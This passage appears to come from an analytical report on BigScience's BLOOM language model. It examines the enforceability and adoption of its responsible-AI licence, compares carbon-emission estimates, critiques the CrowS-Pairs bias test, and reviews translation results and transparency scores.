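The definition of open source matters in EU law as well. The AI Act exempts providers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution". BLOOM's licence allows all four, but not for every purpose. It is unclear from the exemption's wording whether a list of forbidden uses disqualifies a model. The question is likely to matter more to companies that adopt similar licences than to BigScience, which has no legal entity that could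 act as a provider.

### Broad and unclear restrictions

A BigScience member posting as yjernite invited public comments on the licence in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. A researcher with the username murawaki objected to restriction (e), which forbids generating or spreading content "in any context" without disclosing that a machine wrote it. The researcher works on linguistic steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. People could use steganography to evade censorship, but a notice that a machine wrote the text would help censors find it. The researcher feared that the restriction would threaten the whole field if other developers adopted it.

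BigScience's reply thanked the researcher and promised to discuss the comment with other members. It neither defended the wording nor offered an exception.

The objection is persuasive, and it also applies to more ordinary uses. On a literal reading, a person who uses BLOOM to translate a private letter must tell the recipient that the text is machine-generated. The restriction makes much more sense for automated social media accounts and fake news articles, where readers need that information. BigScience could have limited the restriction to content that people publish or use to deceive someone.

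Restriction (m) is also too broad. Its examples concern predictions that a person will commit a crime or fraud, but its opening words cover any information generated for use in an asylum process. A charity that used BLOOM to translate a refugee's statement would seem to break it. This is awkward for a multilingual model whose makers wanted to serve people that technology companies had neglected.

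The RAIL Initiative suggests that someone with a harmless but forbidden use should ask the licensor for permission. This is sensible when the licensor is a company with a legal department, but the charity would have to ask "the participants of BigScience", and the licence does not specify who may answer for them.

Even so, Attachment A is much more precise than a general ban on evil. Contractor and colleagues criticise that kind of ban because most people can convince themselves that they comply. Some vagueness is also hard to avoid in a short document that has to work in many countries.

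### Whether anyone could enforce the licence

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, question whether licences of this kind have any legal basis. A copyright licence has force because the owner could otherwise stop people from copying the work. But Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights are largely not copyrightable, because they could count as purely functional. If this is right, people may not need BigScience's permission to copy BLOOM, and BigScience cannot make that permission conditional on how they use it.

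A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but Henderson and Lemley see two difficulties. Courts in some American jurisdictions will not enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright law does not protect. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it does not bind the stranger who copied the health chatbot's answers. Henderson and Lemley conclude that many use restrictions on downloadable models are probably unenforceable.

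As of December 2024, no developer appeared to have gone to court to enforce use restrictions like those in BLOOM's licence, although there had been suitable cases. For example, people had used Stable Diffusion, an image generator with similar restrictions, to make sexual images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney sued website operators over such images in August 2024, but relied on California law rather than the model's licence.

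The lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it may seem. Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains it, since the largest AI companies can easily afford lawyers. BigScience could not, so it might have stayed out of court even with a strong case. Henderson and Lemley's analysis also concerns American law. Pistilli and colleagues note that courts in Germany and the United States have treated breaches of open-source licences as copyright infringement. Those cases involved software code, which copyright clearly protects, so they do not settle whether it protects model weights.

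Even if the restrictions are valid, it is unclear who could enforce them. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Kyle Mitchell (2023), a lawyer who writes about software licences, examines the successor to BLOOM's licence, whose wording on this point is the same. He notes that developers must make the restrictions enforceable, but he finds no clear duty to enforce them. He imagines another company improving a BigScience model and someone using the improved version to harass him. He cannot tell whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing.

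BLOOM's licence also leaves it unclear who the licensor is, because its definition includes anyone who "may have rights in the Model and/or" distributes it. Hugging Face hosts BLOOM, so it could perhaps claim to be a licensor. Individual contributors might also claim this, but they would first have to show that they hold rights in the weights.

Mitchell would prefer a licence that required developers to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations, and that gave the people harmed a right to sue. This would help victims of misuse, but it would burden every developer who shared a modified model with policing its users, and many volunteers would probably choose a different model. The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion and argues that the restrictions deter people even if nobody enforces them, because a lawsuit is always possible.

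The best argument for BLOOM's licence is that it can deter misuse. Contractor and colleagues point out that large organisations check licences before using software and tend to obey them to avoid litigation. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can work, at least against people who can be identified and held to account. The full BLOOM model needs expensive equipment, so many of its users are likely to be large organisations. The licence might well persuade a hospital supplier to choose another model, but it is unlikely to stop an anonymous harasser.

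Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses, partly because companies also use licence terms to block competitors and discourage research. Laws bind everyone, including people who never accepted a licence, and public authorities can enforce them. Contractor and colleagues see licences as an addition to legislation, useful while lawmakers deliberate. That was a reasonable position in 2022, when the EU AI Act was still a draft, but it is less compelling for uses that legislators have since banned.

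### Later licences and their adoption

After BLOOM's release, people repeatedly asked whether they could redistribute it and share modified versions. They could, but the name "RAIL" did not make this clear, and other developers had released models under similar licences that allowed only research use. The RAIL Initiative therefore introduced the name "OpenRAIL" for licences that allow free use and redistribution subject to behavioural restrictions. BigScience's general version, OpenRAIL-M, is dated 18 August 2022. It is almost the same as BLOOM's licence, but developers can apply it to any model, including image generators.

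Stable Diffusion's developers adapted BLOOM's licence for their own model, which became far more popular than BLOOM. McDuff and colleagues later found that the number of Hugging Face repositories with such licences was growing rapidly. A repository is a page where developers share a model or a version of one.

| Date | Repositories under RAIL licences | Share of licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
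| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

By January 2024, RAIL licences ranked second to Apache 2.0 by number of repositories, at 38 per cent. They ranked fourth when McDuff and colleagues counted downloads instead, so some of the most popular models used other licences.

These figures overstate how many developers chose the restrictions for ethical reasons. Anyone who shares a modified version of Stable Diffusion must keep its restrictions, and text-to-image models were the most common kind under these licences. Many of the 41,700 repositories probably inherited their terms. The clause on derivatives was working as intended, but the count does not measure whether those developers read or followed the restrictions. Several of the paper's authors had helped to create RAIL licences.

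McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had released work under such licences. The developers wanted to share their models but worried about misuse, and one said their team lacked the expertise and resources to write a licence. The comparison of seven licences found considerable overlap, especially on discrimination, disinformation and illegal use, but also enough variation to confuse users. McDuff and colleagues propose a tool that would generate licences from a standard core and let developers add restrictions for fields such as medicine.

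BigCode, an open collaboration that develops models for writing software, made more substantial changes to BigScience's approach. In its *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License*, it kept the rule that modified versions must carry at least the same restrictions and added a ban on generating malware. The next version also requires anyone who shares a modified model to provide a model card at least as good as the original and to document their changes. BigCode made compliance with the restrictions an explicit condition of the rights it grants, whereas BLOOM's licence relied on the general words "subject to". This gives BigCode a clearer argument that a user who breaks a restriction has lost permission to use the model, provided a court accepts that copyright protects the weights.

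## Measurements of carbon, bias and transparency

BigScience estimated the emissions from training BLOOM and tested its output for bias, and the technical report gives results for both. Researchers at Stanford University later scored how much BigScience had disclosed.

### Carbon emissions

Most developers who publish a carbon figure count only the electricity used in training. Le Scao and colleagues drew on life-cycle assessment, a method that adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material extraction to disposal. They lacked data for the whole cycle, so they covered manufacturing the equipment, training the model and running it afterwards. They report emissions in tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that expresses other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

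The technical report puts the emissions from training BLOOM at about 81 tonnes. It refers readers to a more detailed study, *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023), which gives a total of 50.5 tonnes.

| Source of emissions | Technical report (tonnes) | Luccioni and colleagues (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Making the equipment | 11 | 11.2 |
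| Electricity for the training computation | 25 | 24.7 |
| Electricity for idle machines and infrastructure | 45 | 14.6 |
| Total | 81 | 50.5 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the idle machines, and neither paper explains it. Luccioni and colleagues had already published the lower total in a preprint on 3 November 2022, so it is not a later correction. The June 2023 revision of the technical report still gives 81 tonnes. Luccioni co-wrote both papers.

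The lower figure has better support. Luccioni and colleagues measured the power used by the part of Jean Zay that trained BLOOM. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling used 27 kilowatts. Turning on the servers but leaving them idle added 64 kilowatts, and training added about 109 more, for a total of 200. Over the 118 days of training, the first two amounts come to about 257 megawatt-hours (MWh), or 14.6 tonnes of emissions on the French grid. Emitting 45 tonnes in the same period would have required about 278 kilowatts of idle power, more than the whole system used while training. Le Scao and colleagues may have counted more machines or a longer period, but they do not say so.

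The estimate of emissions from making the equipment is probably too low. Luccioni and colleagues assumed 2,500 kilograms for each server and 150 kilograms for each GPU, spread these amounts over six years of use, and assigned BLOOM its share. The GPU figure is a lower bound because Nvidia did not publish its own, and the estimate leaves out network switches and cooling equipment.

The emissions from training electricity depend on how much the computers used and how cleanly the grid produced it. BLOOM took 1,082,990 GPU-hours, and each GPU could use up to 400 watts:

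- 1,082,990 hours × 0.4 kilowatts = about 433,200 kilowatt-hours, or 433 MWh
- 433,200 kilowatt-hours × 57 grams = 24.7 tonnes on the French grid
- 433,200 kilowatt-hours × 231 grams = 100.1 tonnes on the grid that Meta used for its OPT model

OPT has almost the same number of parameters as BLOOM, and its training caused about 70 tonnes of emissions. Training BLOOM caused far less because it took place in France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. BLOOM used about a third more electricity than OPT, 433 MWh against 324, which Le Scao and colleagues describe as "slightly higher". Training OpenAI's GPT-3 caused more emissions than BLOOM both because it used about three times as much electricity and because its grid emitted about seven and a half times as much carbon per unit.

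*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on a later family of models, removes the effect of location by applying the average American rate of 385 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour to every model it compares. At that rate, the 433 MWh used to train BLOOM would have produced about 167 tonnes. Using the French grid did reduce BLOOM's emissions, but a developer elsewhere could not get the same reduction by copying BigScience's training methods.

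The 433 MWh may itself be too high, since it assumes that every GPU used its maximum power throughout. Luccioni and colleagues defend this by noting that the GPUs were busy nearly all the time, but a busy GPU does not always use its maximum power. At the 109 kilowatts they measured, the whole run would have used only about 309 MWh.

The final training run accounted for 37 per cent of the 66.3 tonnes of emissions from the electricity used for computation across the project. Much of the rest came from experiments with smaller models, including 15.2 tonnes for one with 104 billion parameters. Luccioni and colleagues estimate a project total of 123.8 tonnes, including equipment and idle power, but their sum seems to be wrong. They describe adding 73.3 tonnes for these across the project, which would bring the 66.3 tonnes to 139.6, but they appear to have added it to the 50.5 tonnes for the final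 model instead.

Running BLOOM causes further emissions. Luccioni and colleagues monitored the live service for about 18 days at a Google data centre in the central United States, where it answered an average of 558 requests an hour. The service caused about 19 kilograms of emissions a day, which the technical report gives as roughly 20. Keeping the model in memory, ready for requests, used about three-quarters of the energy.

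At 20 kilograms a day, a single copy of BLOOM would take about seven years to emit as much as the 50.5 tonnes from training, and a hundred copies would take less than a month. BigScience cannot know how many people run BLOOM, so it cannot calculate the model's total emissions. Every organisation that keeps its own copy running also reduces any carbon saved by sharing one model instead of training several.

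Developers still count different things when they report emissions:

- *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) covers the electricity for pretraining two language models and adds an estimate of water use. The models used 391 MWh, less than BLOOM, but caused about 154 tonnes of emissions, roughly six times BLOOM's figure for training electricity.
- *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) multiplies the maximum power of the GPUs by a very low rate for hydroelectricity, 4 grams per kilowatt-hour.
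- *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) studies another model trained on Jean Zay and counts more than the BLOOM estimate did. It includes the manufacture of the cooling and power-supply equipment, leaks of refrigerant and diesel for emergency generators.

A total in tonnes means little unless the developer also explains what it covers and gives the electricity use and the grid's carbon intensity, which many developers do not do. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) notes that most researchers have to work backwards from GPU-hours because they have no data on the power that GPUs actually used. This can produce large errors. For example, *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses a general method that gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, mainly because it assumes the wrong location and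 electricity supply. The error is easy to find because BigScience published these details.

### The bias test

Le Scao and colleagues tested BLOOM for bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype, and the other differs only in the group it names, as in "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". They used a revised set of 1,677 pairs in English and French, which includes 200 pairs based on stereotypes collected from French speakers.

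Researchers designed the test for an older kind of model that fills in missing words, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each sentence. For BLOOM, the evaluators instead prompted the model to choose the sentence describing the more likely or realistic situation, and averaged the results over eight runs.

A model that consistently favoured stereotypes would choose them much more than half the time. BLOOM's overall scores were very close to 50 per cent, which Le Scao and colleagues said "suggests an overall absence of bias".

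| Type of stereotype | Number of pairs | English score | French score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 115 | 53.8% | 53.0% |
| Socioeconomic status | 196 | 51.1% | 52.2% |
| Gender | 321 | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Nationality | 253 | 49.3% | 48.5% |
| Disability | 66 | 48.5% | 49.2% |
| All pairs, including other types | 1,677 | 49.8% | 50.6% |

The differences from 50 per cent in this table are all statistically significant, according to the technical report, but they are small. The English score for religion means that BLOOM chose the stereotype in about 62 of 115 pairs, four or five more than half. Random choices would often be that far from half. The significance test therefore probably reflects how consistent the eight runs were, and it gives little reason to expect the same result from new sentences about religion.

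A more serious problem is that BLOOM may not have been able to do the task. A model that picks a sentence at random will also score about 50 per cent, no matter how many stereotypes it has learned. BLOOM's results on other tests make this quite plausible. On several English tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, its average score across prompts was close to chance. On a task that required it to work out what a pronoun referred to, it also scored near the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

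The similar scores across types of stereotype also fit this explanation. Earlier studies of other models had found more bias in some categories than in others. An average near 50 per cent could hide strong biases if BLOOM nearly always chose the stereotype in half of the pairs and nearly always rejected it in the rest.

The evaluators could have included control pairs in which one sentence was obviously more realistic. If BLOOM had usually chosen the right one, its score on the stereotypes would be much more informative. They could also have compared the probabilities that BLOOM assigned to the two sentences without asking it a question, which anyone with the weights can still do.

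Le Scao and colleagues call their test preliminary and acknowledge many of its limits. The revised set fixes only some of the flaws that other researchers had found in the original pairs. Evidence that the original test measures bias does not automatically apply to the new version. The test also covers only two of BLOOM's 46 languages, and few bias tests exist for the others. The authors recommend comparing the results with other measures and later describe their findings more cautiously as suggesting "a limited presence of bias". Even that claim is too strong without evidence that BLOOM understood the prompts.

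The technical report also includes results from HELM, a benchmark that compares language models on English tasks after giving them five examples. BLOOM was among the best models for fairness, average for bias and slightly more toxic than average. These results are relative to other models of the time, so an average score for bias does not mean that BLOOM had little bias. HELM did not test BLOOM in its other languages.

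### Translation between Swahili and Yoruba

BLOOM's evaluators tested translation by giving the model one example and scoring its output with spBLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared BLOOM with M2M-100, a much smaller model trained specifically for translation.

| Translation | BLOOM | M2M-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili to Yoruba | 1.3 | 1.3 |
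| Yoruba to Swahili | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| English to Yoruba | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Yoruba to English | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to French | 45.0 | 42.0 |

BLOOM's translations between Swahili and Yoruba were practically useless. Yoruba seems to be the main problem, since BLOOM translated Swahili into English quite well but did badly whenever Yoruba was involved. It would therefore have been of very little use to Yoruba speakers as a translator. M2M-100 also translated Yoruba badly, so the failure was not unique to BigScience's methods.

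Results for Yoruba were also weak in another experiment. The evaluators trained simple classifiers to detect grammatical features, such as whether a subject was singular or plural, from BLOOM's internal representation of a sentence. The average score for Yoruba was 0.36, below the 0.43 from random guessing.

Le Scao and colleagues attribute the poor translations to a lack of training text, saying that BLOOM was trained on fewer than 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in each language. But their own list of the training data includes 236 megabytes of Swahili and 90 megabytes of Yoruba, enough for millions of tokens. These amounts are still tiny compared with the English text, so their explanation may be right even though the number is wrong. Similarity between languages also matters. BLOOM translated well from Galician, which it was not trained on, probably because Galician closely resembles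 Portuguese.

The technical report gives no translation scores for the other Niger-Congo languages, and its summarisation tests cover nine languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa. These tests therefore do not show whether BLOOM could write useful text in most of the African languages on its list.

### Transparency scores

*Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, June 2023) assessed ten developers against the European Parliament's draft of the law. The draft contained 22 requirements for developers of general-purpose models. The researchers chose the 12 they could check from public information, which covered training data, computing, the model and its deployment. They scored each developer from 0 to 4 on each requirement.

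BLOOM came first with 36 points out of 48. Tech Brew (2023) reported 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Developers who released their models openly generally did well on data and computing but worse on deployment, because they had less control over what happened after release. PaLM 2, which Google kept on its own servers, received 11 of the 12 points for deployment.

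This result does not show that BLOOM complied with the AI Act, because the researchers wrote their own scoring rules and left out ten requirements, including some of the most demanding. The law was also still changing, as EU negotiators reached political agreement only in December 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024).

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., October 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions. It assessed BigScience through BLOOMZ, the group's version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions. BLOOMZ scored 53, one point behind Meta's Llama 2 and above the average of 37. Its results varied greatly by subject.

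| Subject | BLOOMZ | Llama 2 | Average of ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Work on the data | 86% | 29% | 17% |
| Computing, energy and emissions | 14% | 57% | 17% |
| Training methods | 100% | 75% | 48% |
| Risks | 0% | 57% | 24% |
| Measures to reduce risks | 0% | 60% | 26% |
| Usage policy | 20% | 40% | 44% |

The high scores for data reflect BigScience's unusually full account of its sources and the people who worked on them. BLOOMZ was the only model to earn points for disclosing its data sources and how its developers selected them. It also earned a point for stating which uses were forbidden, but none for explaining how the restrictions would be enforced.

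The low score for computing is surprising, given how much BigScience had published about BLOOM's energy use and emissions. Bommasani and colleagues gave no credit for those figures because nobody had updated them to include the extra training for BLOOMZ. This was reasonable, since someone choosing BLOOMZ needs information about that model. But points for energy and carbon would have put BLOOMZ ahead of Llama 2, so the order of the top two means little. BLOOMZ also received no points for evaluations of unintended harm or outside evaluations of its risks.

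The technical report lists two of the researchers as contributors to BLOOM: Bommasani worked on its training data, and Shayne Longpre, who also co-wrote the index, worked on its evaluation. For both comparisons, two people scored each item independently, and the researchers published their reasons for the scores, so readers can check whether they favoured BLOOM.

Neither comparison measures how much harm a model does. A developer that reports serious risks can score higher than one that has a safer model but publishes nothing, so BLOOMZ's zero for risks does not show that it was more dangerous than Llama 2. Klyman told Axios, in *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), that developers often did not disclose how well their safety measures worked, so researchers could not tell how risky some models were. The index also gives a developer the same point for reporting 500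 tonnes of emissions as for reporting 25, so readers would still have to judge the harm themselves even if developers disclosed everything.
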